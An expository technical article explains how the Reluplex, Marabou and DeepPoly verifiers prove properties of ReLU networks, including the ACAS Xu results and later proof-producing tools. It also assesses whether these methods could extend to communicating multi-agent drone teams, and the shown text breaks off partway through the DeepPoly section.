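# Neural network verification with Reluplex and DeepPoly, and why it does not scale to communicating multi-agent systems

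## What it means to verify a neural network or a team of communicating agents

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the use of logic and mathematics to prove facts about software. A verifier takes a trained network and a statement about its behaviour, and tries to prove that the statement holds for every input in some range, which usually contains infinitely many inputs. The field grew once engineers began to consider neural networks for jobs like keeping aircraft from colliding, where one bad output can kill people.

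Reluplex and DeepPoly have become standard examples of verification tools. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an exact search for an input that violates the statement. DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues, 2019) computes bounds guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce. Both tools were designed for single networks. A drone fleet may carry one network per drone, all sending each other messages, and it is much less clear how much such tools can verify in that setting.

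### What a ReLU network computes

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function to the result. The most common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, x): it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If $V_{i-1}$ is the list of values in one layer, the next layer is

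$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i),$$

where training has set the weights $W_i$ and the biases $B_i$.

Katz and colleagues use a running example small enough to check by hand. There is one input x. Two hidden nodes compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the output node adds them, so the network computes the absolute value of x. (The paper describes the output as identical to the input. For the equations it gives, that is true only when x is not negative, which covers the range it goes on to query.)

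When x is positive, the first ReLU is active, meaning that its input is positive and passes through, and the second is inactive, so the network computes x. When x is negative, only the second ReLU is active, and the network computes −x. A choice of active or inactive for every ReLU is called an activation pattern. Under any one pattern the network is a linear function, which is easy to reason about. Unstable ReLUs, which are active for some allowed inputs and inactive for others, make verification harder. Both ReLUs here are unstable if x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but neither is if x must lie between 0.2 and 1, and verification then needs only basic algebra.

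### Specifications, proofs and the answers a verifier can give

A specification defines which inputs are allowed and what must be true of their outputs. The most common example is local robustness. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally-robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to x and to every x′ with $\|x - x'\|_\infty \le \delta$, meaning that x′ differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. For an image classifier, this means that changing each pixel value by at most δ cannot change the label. A network can be robust at x and still misclassify it, because the definition requires only that the label be the same throughout the neighbourhood.

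A second example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 small ReLU networks in place of a lookup table of over two gigabytes. Each network receives the distance to an intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (carry on as before), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The lowest score wins. An obvious rule is that the system should never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues write this rule down as property φ3, with these allowed inputs:

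- distance from 1,500 to 1,800 feet;
- angle to the intruder within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- intruder's relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly opposite;
- own speed of at least 980 feet per second, and intruder's speed of at least 960.

For all of these, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest. The formal version is much narrower than the English sentence. Headings run from −π to π, so the third condition includes intruders up to 2.4 degrees off a head-on course to one side but excludes their mirror images on the other. A proof covers only the inputs inside the specified box.

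Testing checks only individual inputs. Engineers had earlier put the collision-avoidance system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that this cannot show the absence of faults in a network with continuous inputs. Between any two tested inputs lie others that nobody tried. A verifier has to reason about the whole box of inputs at once, and it usually does so by looking for a counterexample, an allowed input with a forbidden output. If no counterexample can exist, the solver reports "unsatisfiable", which confuses newcomers because it means that the property holds. The field's annual competition follows the same convention. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem instance as a network, a condition on inputs and outputs that describes a counterexample, and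 a time limit. A tool can answer that the property holds, that it is violated, or that the result is unknown.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) treats soundness as a requirement for every formal method and completeness as a property many methods give up for speed.

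The absolute-value network shows what the trade looks like. Let x range from −1 to 1. Each hidden node then lies between 0 and 1, so a method that bounds the nodes separately concludes that their sum lies between 0 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because the two nodes can never both be positive. The interval from 0 to 2 is an over-approximation: a set that contains every value the system can take, and possibly values it cannot. Three specifications then fare differently:

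| Required of the output | Truth | Bounding each node separately | Checking each activation pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 2.5 | true | proved | proved |
| at most 1.5 | true | unknown | proved |
| at most 0.5 | false | unknown | counterexample, e.g. x = 1 |

The bounding method is sound, since it never certifies anything false, but incomplete. On its own, it cannot distinguish the second row, where the failure is a false alarm, from the third. DeepPoly belongs to this family, though its bounds are much tighter than those from plain intervals. Reluplex is sound and complete, so in principle its final answer is never "unknown". In practice, the search can run out of time before reaching an answer, as it did on some of the ACAS Xu queries.

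Of the two definite answers, a counterexample is easier to check, because one can run the network on it. A claim of proof has no such quick test, so when tools disagree, the competition's organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation. They also deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one.

The soundness proof for Reluplex assumes exact real numbers, but the implementation uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues concede that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness. Urban and Miné note that this gap is typical of complete tools, and that DeepPoly's designers did account for rounding. Rounding also affects counterexamples. Since 2026 the competition has accepted a counterexample as evidence against a rival's proof only if it meets the specification exactly when the organisers run the network.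 A counterexample whose output misses the specification by no more than 0.0001 is not penalised, but it does not count against the rival's proof.

### Agents that observe, send messages and act

So far, verification has involved one network, one input and one output. A multi-agent system has several networks acting over time. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) studies teams of simulated drones that must reach three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. One time step goes as follows.

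1. Each drone observes part of the state: its own position and velocity, any target within two cells, and how many neighbours it has.
2. Its network turns the observation into a message, one of 128 possible codes.
3. The drone receives the messages of all drones within a distance of 8, and its network blends them into a single list of numbers, using weights learned in training.
4. From its observation and the blended messages, the network chooses an action: stay, or move one cell up, down, left or right.
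5. The actions together change the joint state, meaning the states of all agents and of the environment taken together, and the next step begins.

An episode lasts at most 200 steps. A system like this is a closed loop, because a network's action changes the state it receives next. The system's size depends on the number of agents N, the number of time steps T, the number of ReLUs n in each agent's network, the number of possible messages K, and the number of states |S| each agent can be in. Some designs also let agents exchange several rounds of messages before anyone acts, so the size also depends on the number of rounds per step, R.

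Drones that can spot a target from only two cells away but hear each other from eight have good reason to communicate. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an early paper on the subject, notes that agents gain from communicating only when there are several of them and none can observe the whole state. In its setting, messages have no direct effect on the environment or the reward, and the agents have to develop a protocol during training because nobody fixes the meaning of the messages beforehand. This makes a specification awkward to write. No engineer decided what code 57 means, so a rule such as "when warned, turn away" doesn't establish which messages count as warnings.

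*A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) notes that messages may go to all agents or only to chosen groups. Systems also differ in when messages can take effect. In the formulation in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, an agent broadcasts its messages as it acts, so they can influence the other agents only afterwards. In Farooq and Iqbal's system, a message influences its receivers within the same step.

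Communication changes what determines a network's possible inputs. For a single network, the specification defines the allowed inputs. When a drone listens to its neighbours, part of its input is the output of other networks, so the messages it can actually receive depend on what those networks do in the same situation. A verifier can allow every combination of messages, which is sound but may include situations that never arise, or it can include the other networks in the proof.

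### From one output to the behaviour of a team

People usually want a team to guarantee that no two agents ever collide. This property constrains whole histories, whereas φ3 constrains one output of one network. Even with a single controlled aircraft, a network could satisfy φ3 while every encounter that φ3 describes ended in a crash. In these encounters, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet away, so at equal altitude they meet in less than a second. A strong turn, at three degrees per second, moves an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time.

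In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the prototype in closed loop, working backwards from states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart at the same altitude. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies in a straight line, they found encounters in which the original networks steer the aircraft into a collision. This does not contradict the work of Katz and colleagues, who had proved φ3 for all 42 networks on which they tested it but left the question of whether the advisories prevent collisions to later work.

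For several agents, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give a precise version of what has to hold. A path is a sequence of joint states in which each state follows from the last through the agents' observations and actions and whatever the environment may do. A property is a formula about paths, built with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and the system satisfies it if every path from every allowed starting state does. "No collision" becomes

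$$\text{always, for all agents } i \ne j:\quad p_i \ne p_j,$$

with $p_i$ the position of agent i. Hosseini and colleagues prove that checking properties without a time limit is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case, while properties over a fixed number of steps are decidable. Their model has no separate message channel: agents observe the environment and nothing else, so messages would have to become part of the environment's state.

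Farooq and Iqbal use a weaker collision property, which requires that the probability of two drones ever sharing a cell during an episode be at most 1 percent when the drones start in random positions. A team could satisfy this property and still collide from some particular starting positions. Reluplex and DeepPoly verify properties over all allowed inputs and do not compute probabilities, so even a very fast version of either could not verify this property as stated.

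### The claim that these tools do not scale

Farooq and Iqbal write in the related work section of their June 2026 paper that Reluplex and DeepPoly verify single networks but "do not scale to multi-agent systems with communication". This claim helps motivate their own approach, which replaces each network with a decision tree and checks the trees instead. They did not run either tool on a team of agents, and in that sentence they cite only the two papers that introduced the tools. The claim may well be correct, but it is best read as received wisdom.

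Their introduction gives two reasons. The first is that verifying a neural network is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. But this is already true of single networks, which both tools verify anyway, so it cannot by itself explain why teams should be out of reach. The second is that the number of joint states grows as |S|<sup>N</sup>. On the drones' grid, five drones have 400<sup>5</sup> combinations of positions, about ten trillion, not counting velocities or messages. This is a serious obstacle for explicit-state model checking, which enumerates the reachable states one by one. Reluplex and DeepPoly instead describe whole regions of inputs with inequalities. Reluplex is limited by the number of activation patterns, and DeepPoly by the looseness of its bounds. Both problems may get much worse when networks feed each other over many steps, but showing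 this requires a separate argument from the growth in joint states.

Farooq and Iqbal also cite a survey by Garg and colleagues, *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023), for the claim that verifying learned communication policies is an important open challenge. The survey's abstract does list "communication-related practical issues" among the open problems, but this is weaker evidence that existing methods don't scale to communicating teams than a failed attempt to use them would be. Later in their paper, Farooq and Iqbal suggest that solvers or bounding methods of the Reluplex and DeepPoly kind "might narrow the gap" they found between discrete and continuous messages, so they seem to think such methods could be of some use for communicating teams.

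Katz and colleagues once gave Reluplex two side-by-side copies of the same network to prove a stronger form of robustness that holds for all inputs. The encoding doubled the number of ReLUs, and they succeeded only on small networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, the standard language for writing specifications could not declare several networks in one problem until version 2.0 came out in 2026.

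The claim also doesn't specify the size of system involved. A tool could easily verify two agents with fifty ReLUs each over three steps but be unable to verify seven drones over a 200-step episode.

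## Reluplex: exact search with a modified simplex method

The size of problem Reluplex can handle depends mostly on how many activation patterns it must examine in its search for a counterexample. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2<sup>n</sup> patterns. The networks that Katz and colleagues verified have 300 ReLUs, and 2<sup>300</sup> has 91 digits, so the method is useful only if it can skip almost all of the patterns.

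### Satisfiability modulo theories and simplex

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is a technique for deciding whether a formula that mixes logic with something else, such as arithmetic, can be true. Take the formula

$$(x \ge 1 \ \text{ or } \ x \le -1) \quad\text{and}\quad x + y = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad y \ge 0.$$

An SMT solver combines a satisfiability (SAT) engine, which handles the logic, with a theory solver, which handles the arithmetic. The SAT engine treats "x ≥ 1" as a variable that is either true or false, and might start by setting it to true. The theory solver then derives that y must be −1 or less, which contradicts y ≥ 0, and reports the conflict. The SAT engine backtracks and tries x ≤ −1, and the theory solver finds the solution x = −1, y = 1. Reluplex is a theory solver for linear equations, linear inequalities and ReLUs.

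For linear equations and inequalities alone, the standard theory solver is the simplex method. It stores a current value for every variable, along with a lower and an upper bound. It also stores a set of equations, the tableau, which expresses some variables (the basic variables) in terms of the rest (the non-basic variables). The current values always satisfy the equations but may violate the bounds. Simplex repairs these violations one at a time, using two operations:

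- An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates every basic variable that depends on it.
- A pivot rearranges an equation so that a basic and a non-basic variable swap roles. Simplex can only change non-basic variables directly, so it has to pivot before it can repair a basic one.

Suppose the only equation is s = p + q, where p and q must lie between 0 and 1 and s must be at least 3. Simplex can raise s to 3 by raising p to 3, then bring p back down to 1 by raising q to 2. But q is now too high, and it cannot come down because s is already at its lower bound and p at its upper bound. Whenever a basic variable violates a bound and no non-basic variable in its equation can move within its own bounds to reduce the violation, the constraints have no solution.

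### The cost of treating each ReLU as an either-or

The weighted sums in a neural network fit straight into a tableau. ReLUs don't, because max(0, x) is not linear. The obvious fix is to write each ReLU, with input b and output f, as an either-or:

$$(b \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ f = b) \quad\text{or}\quad (b \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ f = 0).$$

The SAT engine chooses a side for every ReLU, and simplex solves the resulting linear problem. A network with n ReLUs can produce up to 2<sup>n</sup> linear problems. Katz and colleagues report that solvers run into this worst case in practice and that the encoding works only for very small networks. Before Reluplex, dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

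### How Reluplex repairs a broken ReLU

Reluplex also gives each ReLU two variables. The backward-facing variable b is the ReLU's input and connects it to the previous layer, while the forward-facing variable f is its output and connects it to the next. Reluplex keeps the rule f = max(0, b) on a separate list instead of choosing at the start whether each ReLU is active or inactive. The current values can break this rule temporarily, just as they can break their bounds in simplex.

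The search first repairs any violated bounds with ordinary simplex steps. It then picks a ReLU whose two variables disagree and applies one of these rules:

- Update<sub>b</sub> sets b equal to f. This requires b to be non-basic.
- Update<sub>f</sub> sets f equal to max(0, b). This requires f to be non-basic.
- PivotForRelu makes b or f non-basic, so that one of the two updates can go ahead.
- ReluSplit divides the search into two cases, one with b ≤ 0 and one with b ≥ 0. It applies only if the bounds on b still allow both signs.

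If b is −0.3 and f is 0.5, for example, Update<sub>b</sub> raises b to 0.5 and Update<sub>f</sub> lowers f to 0. Either change can push another variable out of bounds, and repairing that with simplex may break another ReLU. To stop this from going on forever, the implementation counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on any ReLU whose count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. There are finitely many ReLUs to split on, so the search must eventually end.

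The proof that Reluplex is complete uses a cruder strategy, which splits on every ReLU first and then runs simplex on each resulting case. This is the either-or encoding again, so there are still 2<sup>n</sup> cases in the worst case. The paper's appendix proves that the verification problem is NP-complete, so a clever choice of rules is unlikely to eliminate the exponential worst case.

Repairs mainly help when a counterexample exists, since they can lead to it without any splits. To prove a property, Reluplex must rule out every case, and it can rule out a case only when the equations and bounds have no solution even without the requirement that f = ReLU(b). The number of splits a proof needs therefore depends heavily on how tight the bounds are.

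### A two-neuron example

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the rules on the small absolute-value network, asking whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. Call the input x, the output y, and the variables of the two ReLUs b₁, f₁, b₂ and f₂. The tableau starts with three equations:

$$a_1 = b_1 - x, \qquad a_2 = b_2 + x, \qquad a_3 = y - f_1 - f_2.$$

The extra variables a₁, a₂ and a₃ have both bounds set to 0, which forces b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. Every variable starts at 0.

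| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ is 0.5 and must be 0 |
| Pivot a₃ with f₁, reset a₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ is not max(0, b₁) |
| Update<sub>b</sub> on the first ReLU | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₁ is 0.5 and must be 0 |
| Pivot a₁ with x, reset a₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₂ is 0.5 and must be 0 |
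| Pivot a₂ with b₂, reset a₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

In the last row, every variable is within its bounds and both ReLU constraints hold, so x = 0.5 is a solution. Reluplex found it without any splits and never changed the second ReLU's output.

Both ReLUs in the example are stable when x is between 0 and 1, so a solver could have fixed their phases before starting. The example shows how the rules work, but it isn't evidence that they save splits on hard problems.

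### Tighter bounds and fewer splits

Reluplex can work out new bounds from the tableau as it goes. If a basic variable x<sub>i</sub> equals a sum of terms c<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>, it can't be smaller than

$$\sum_{c_j > 0} c_j\, l_j + \sum_{c_j < 0} c_j\, u_j,$$

where l<sub>j</sub> and u<sub>j</sub> are the lower and upper bounds of x<sub>j</sub>. Swapping l and u gives an upper bound. If the new bounds show that a ReLU's input or output must be positive, the ReLU is active and needs no split. If they show that its input must be negative, it is inactive.

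This is enough to prove that the absolute-value network's output stays below 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1, which bounding each node separately could not do. Suppose the output is at least 1.5. Each hidden node contributes at most 1, so each must contribute at least 0.5. Both ReLUs are therefore active, so the first requires x ≥ 0.5 and the second requires x ≤ −0.5, which is a contradiction. The proof again needs no splits. It works because it reasons backwards from the forbidden output, whereas the simpler method only pushes the input bounds forwards.

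Simplex solvers often use bound tightening sparingly because it takes time, but Katz and colleagues found it well worthwhile. Their implementation tightens the bounds of one variable after every pivot and goes through the whole tableau every few thousand pivots. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs, or about 30 out of 300, was often enough for tighter bounds to fix all the others. Thirty independent splits would still give about a billion cases, so the method also has to abandon many of them early.

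Conflict analysis, a standard technique in SAT and SMT solvers, helps with this. Suppose the solver is eight splits deep and finds a variable whose lower bound exceeds its upper bound. Ordinary backtracking would undo only the eighth split. But if the contradiction follows from the fifth, the solver can undo splits eight, seven and six at once, because no choice on those three could have avoided it.

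The appendix describes one more shortcut. If the lower bound on a ReLU's input is slightly negative, such as −0.0001, the solver can set it to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. Any solution it finds this way is valid, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, because the solver hasn't searched the cases where that input is between −0.0001 and 0.

### Why rounding errors matter

Reluplex may need millions of pivots on a large network, and each pivot multiplies and divides numbers throughout the tableau. With exact fractions, the numerators and denominators can become very long. Katz and colleagues used floating point, which rounds each number to a fixed precision, because they estimate that exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower.

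As a safeguard against numerical error, the program puts the current non-basic values into the original equations after every 5,000 pivots and measures how far the basic variables have drifted. If the total error is over 0.000001, it rebuilds the current tableau from the original one, usually with far fewer pivots than the search had used to get there. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds.

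This makes large errors unlikely, but the rebuild also uses floating point, and a slightly wrong bound between two checks could lead Reluplex to rule out a case that contains a real counterexample. Reluplex did not produce proofs that an outside program could check, and Katz and colleagues left these to future work.

### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu in 2017

The ACAS Xu prototype has 45 networks, one trained for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Together, the 45 networks take up less than three megabytes.

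Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit. Each query tested whether some output could reach a given value. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none of the queries, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each, faster than Reluplex did, but timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, seven in under ten seconds and the other in 93 seconds. Because all eight queries had solutions, the test measured how well the tools find an input that satisfies a query, and it gives little evidence of how well they prove that none exists.

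The main evaluation used ten properties of the kind engineers might want to certify:

| Property | Networks tested | Outcome | Hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1: distant, slow intruder, so the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 109.6 for the 41 |
| φ2: same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23.0 |
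| φ3: intruder ahead and approaching, never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved on all | 7.8 |
| φ4: intruder ahead, flying away but slower, never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved on all | 3.5 |
| φ5: intruder near and approaching from the left, so "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| φ6: intruder far enough away, so "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50.1 |
| φ7: large vertical separation, never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
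| φ8: large vertical separation after "weak left", so "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11.1 |
| φ9: nearby intruder after "weak right", so "strong left" | 1 | proved | 27.7 |
| φ10: distant intruder, so "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

The 41 proofs of φ1 took 394,517 seconds in total, or about 2 hours and 40 minutes per network. They needed about 1.5 million splits, or roughly 37,000 per network. This is a lot of work for a network with 300 ReLUs, but far fewer than 2<sup>300</sup> splits. The largest reported depth of nested splits is 69, for φ8, which is also far below 300. For properties tested on several networks, the paper gives only the average of each network's maximum depth, so some individual searches may have gone deeper.

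The two properties were violated for different reasons. For φ8, Reluplex found an input on which the network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace. Engineers had already seen this problem in simulations and planned to retrain the network. For φ2, Katz and colleagues decided that the violations were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so the specification needed correcting.

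In the single timeout on φ7, the solver had to cover nearly every input the network might receive: every angle and heading, any distance up to 60,760 feet, and almost any speed. The robustness tests show the effect of a larger input region more clearly, since they vary the region and hold the network fixed. Around one input, Reluplex proved robustness in 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 but took 14,560 seconds for δ = 0.1. Making the neighbourhood ten times wider in each coordinate made the proof about 2,400 times slower, presumably because more ReLUs became unstable.

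### Marabou, the successor to Reluplex

The 2017 figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the research group later built a new tool, Marabou. According to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), it began as a from-scratch reimplementation of Reluplex and has since changed a great deal. DeepSoI has replaced the original procedure as the default. It adds up how far all the ReLUs are from being correct and adjusts the variables to reduce the total, which reaches zero only at a solution. When it splits, it chooses the ReLU that seems to affect the total most.

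By default, Marabou also runs a DeepPoly analysis each time the search reaches a new case, and the search then uses the resulting bounds. Marabou therefore combines two approaches that are usually cited as alternatives, so asking whether "Reluplex" or "DeepPoly" scales to some kind of system is slightly outdated.

Marabou 2.0 accepts more than ten kinds of non-linear function, while early versions accepted only ReLU and maximum. The tool's entry in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists convolutional and graph neural networks among the architectures it supports. Wu and colleagues compared version 2.0 with an early version of Marabou on 745 queries. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263, and its typical peak memory use was 57 megabytes, down from 604. The comparison did not include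 the original Reluplex program.

#### Proofs that another program can check

Marabou can now record a proof that a separate program can check, which partly closes the gap that floating point left in 2017. In the small simplex example, the equation p + q − s = 0 can't hold because its left side is at most 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. A checker can confirm this from the equation and the bounds alone, without repeating the search. Marabou stores a similar calculation for every case it rules out, in a tree that mirrors the splits.

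Wu and colleagues report such proofs for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, with over 1.46 million closed cases in total. The size of these trees is itself a problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a Marabou proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons.

A newer tool built on Marabou uses the proofs to speed up the search as well. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, describe how it works. When the search closes off a case, PICID examines the proof to see which splits it actually relied on. If the contradiction needed only "ReLU 12 active" and "ReLU 40 inactive", for instance, the solver can rule out that combination everywhere else too. PICID also writes its proofs in a standard format, for an independent checker that uses exact arithmetic. With a 90-minute limit per query,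 the results on 180 ACAS Xu queries were:

| Tool | Violations found | Properties reported as proved | Proofs that passed a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, writing proofs in the standard format | 40 | 82 | 82 |
| PICID | 42 | 95 | 94 |
| PICID, parallel search on 16 cores | 45 | 110 | 98 |
| NeuralSAT, a competing verifier | 45 | 135 | 58 |

NeuralSAT answered every query, so the best exact tools can now handle these networks. But fewer than half of the expected proofs passed a check, mostly because NeuralSAT failed to produce one or the checker ran out of time or memory. The checker also uses floating-point arithmetic. Isac and colleagues acknowledge that PICID is slower than the leading verifiers. PICID omits some of the bounding methods that make those tools fast, because the proofs would be hard to write down.

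Their results also show that rounding errors are a practical concern. On another benchmark of small networks, PICID reported one property as proved although Marabou had found a violation. The proof contained gaps at the steps where rounding may have caused the mistake, so a user who looked at the proof would have had a warning. The checker rejected two other proofs on the same benchmark. The proofs also don't cover the simplifications that Marabou makes before the search starts.

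General-purpose solvers seem to have made little progress on this kind of problem. When Isac and colleagues tried cvc5, the successor to CVC4, it did not solve any ACAS Xu query within two hours.

#### The latest results

The most recent Marabou figures come from *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026). Before the search begins, the method takes each unstable ReLU in turn, assumes first that it is active and then that it is inactive, and runs a quick DeepPoly analysis and a short simplex check under each assumption. If one assumption leads to a contradiction, the solver permanently fixes the ReLU in the other state. If an assumption forces the state of another ReLU, the solver records the link, for example that ReLU 40 must be active whenever ReLU 12 is. During the search, a SAT engine uses these links to discard impossible cases without further arithmetic.

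Davis and Wu added this method to a version of Marabou that already learned from proofs in the way PICID does, and gave each query 20 minutes and four processor cores. On ACAS Xu, the method raised the number of proved properties from 99 to 124 and reduced timeouts from 40 to 15. The average proof took 76 seconds, down from 142. The method did not increase the number of violations found. Both versions found the same 24 on ACAS Xu, and on a set of language-processing networks the new version found 575, compared with 596 for the older one. Davis and Wu attribute the lower count to chance, since the method changes the order in which the solver explores cases.

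These tools still struggle with larger networks. Isac and colleagues also tested handwritten-digit classifiers with 512 or 1,024 ReLUs, and even the parallel version of PICID answered only 269 of 540 queries in the time allowed. On a different set of digit classifiers, Davis and Wu's method still timed out on 85 of 251. These results don't set a firm limit on network size, because difficulty also depends on the property and the input region, but exact search with Marabou clearly does not handle a thousand ReLUs routinely.

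Marabou has already dealt with problems in which several networks feed one another. Wu and colleagues describe a project that looked for infinite loops in a navigating robot's behaviour. The researchers gave Marabou k copies of the robot's network, one for each time step, with constraints that turned each action into the next state, and asked whether the final state could equal the first. Marabou found loops that gradient-based methods had missed, and the researchers later saw such loops on a real robot. However, the project involved a single robot that did not send or receive messages.

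## DeepPoly: bounding a network's outputs with linear inequalities

DeepPoly works through the network once, layer by layer, and computes bounds on every neuron that hold for all allowed inputs, rather than searching for counterexamples. Because it never splits into cases, its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and it can handle tens of thousands of ReLUs. The tradeoff is that it sometimes fails to prove properties that are true.

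### Abstract interpretation

DeepPoly is a form of abstract interpretation, a technique that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing computer programs. Applied to a neural network, abstract interpretation starts from a description of a set of inputs, such as "every pixel is within 0.01 of its original value", rather than a single input. It uses this to describe all the values the first layer could take, then uses that description to describe the second layer, and so on. The abstract domain is the form these descriptions take. An abstract transformer is the rule that turns a description of an operation's inputs into a description of its outputs.

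If no transformer leaves out a value that can occur, the last description over-approximates the network's outputs. The network then meets the specification if everything in that description does.

### Intervals, zonotopes and polyhedra

The simplest domain, used in the absolute-value example, stores a separate interval for each neuron. It takes very little computation but ignores how neurons' values depend on each other. For example, if p = 1 + e and q = 1 − e, with e between −1 and 1, intervals bound p + q between 0 and 4, although the sum is always 2.

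Zonotopes fix this by representing each neuron as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1. In the example, p and q share the noise term e, so it cancels and the sum is 2. Zonotopes therefore handle weighted sums exactly. They are less suited to unstable ReLUs, because a zonotope is always symmetric about its centre and the graph of a ReLU isn't.

General polyhedra allow any set of linear inequalities between neurons. They are the most precise of the three, but the number of inequalities can grow exponentially. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) consider general polyhedra infeasible for networks with thousands of neurons. Their domain, DeepPoly, limits the polyhedron to two inequalities per neuron.

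| Domain | Stored for each neuron | Weighted sums | Unstable ReLUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | two numbers | approximate | exact range | very low |
| Zonotopes | one sum of shared noise terms | exact | approximate | moderate |
| DeepPoly | two linear bounds and two numbers | exact | approximate | moderate |
| General polyhedra | any number of inequalities | exact | approximate, but tighter | up to exponential |

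### What DeepPoly records for each neuron

Like Reluplex, DeepPoly treats the weighted sum and the ReLU as two separate nodes. For each node x<sub>i</sub>, it stores four things:

- a linear lower bound, which is a constant plus a weighted sum of earlier nodes;
- a linear upper bound of the same form;
- a number l<sub>i</sub> that x<sub>i</sub> never falls below;
- a number u<sub>i</sub> that x<sub>i</sub> never exceeds.

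The interval from l<sub>i</sub> to u<sub>i</sub> must contain every value the linear bounds allow. For a weighted sum, both linear bounds are the sum itself, so DeepPoly loses no precision at that step.

For a ReLU with input x between l and u, there are three cases.

1. If u ≤ 0, the ReLU is inactive, and both bounds are 0.
2. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is active, and both bounds are x.
3. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and DeepPoly uses the linear relaxation

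$$\lambda x \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}, \qquad \lambda \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The upper bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). No lower line would work, because the ReLU touches this one at both ends. Any line λx with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. DeepPoly considers only the lines 0 and x, and picks the one that leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper bounds. That area is ½u(u − l) for 0 and ½(−l)(u − l) for x, so DeepPoly uses 0 when u ≤ −l and x otherwise. If the input ranges from −1 to 3, for example, the areas are 6 and 2, and DeepPoly chooses x. It must then record −1 as the ReLU's lowest possible value, even though a ReLU is never negative, because the lower bound x reaches −1.

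Keeping both lower bounds would be more precise, but the number of combinations would grow exponentially. If a neuron adds two ReLU outputs with two lower bounds each, there are four ways to combine them into a lower bound on the sum. With p such ReLUs there are 2<sup>p</sup> combinations, so a layer with 100 unstable ReLUs would give about 10<sup>30</sup>.

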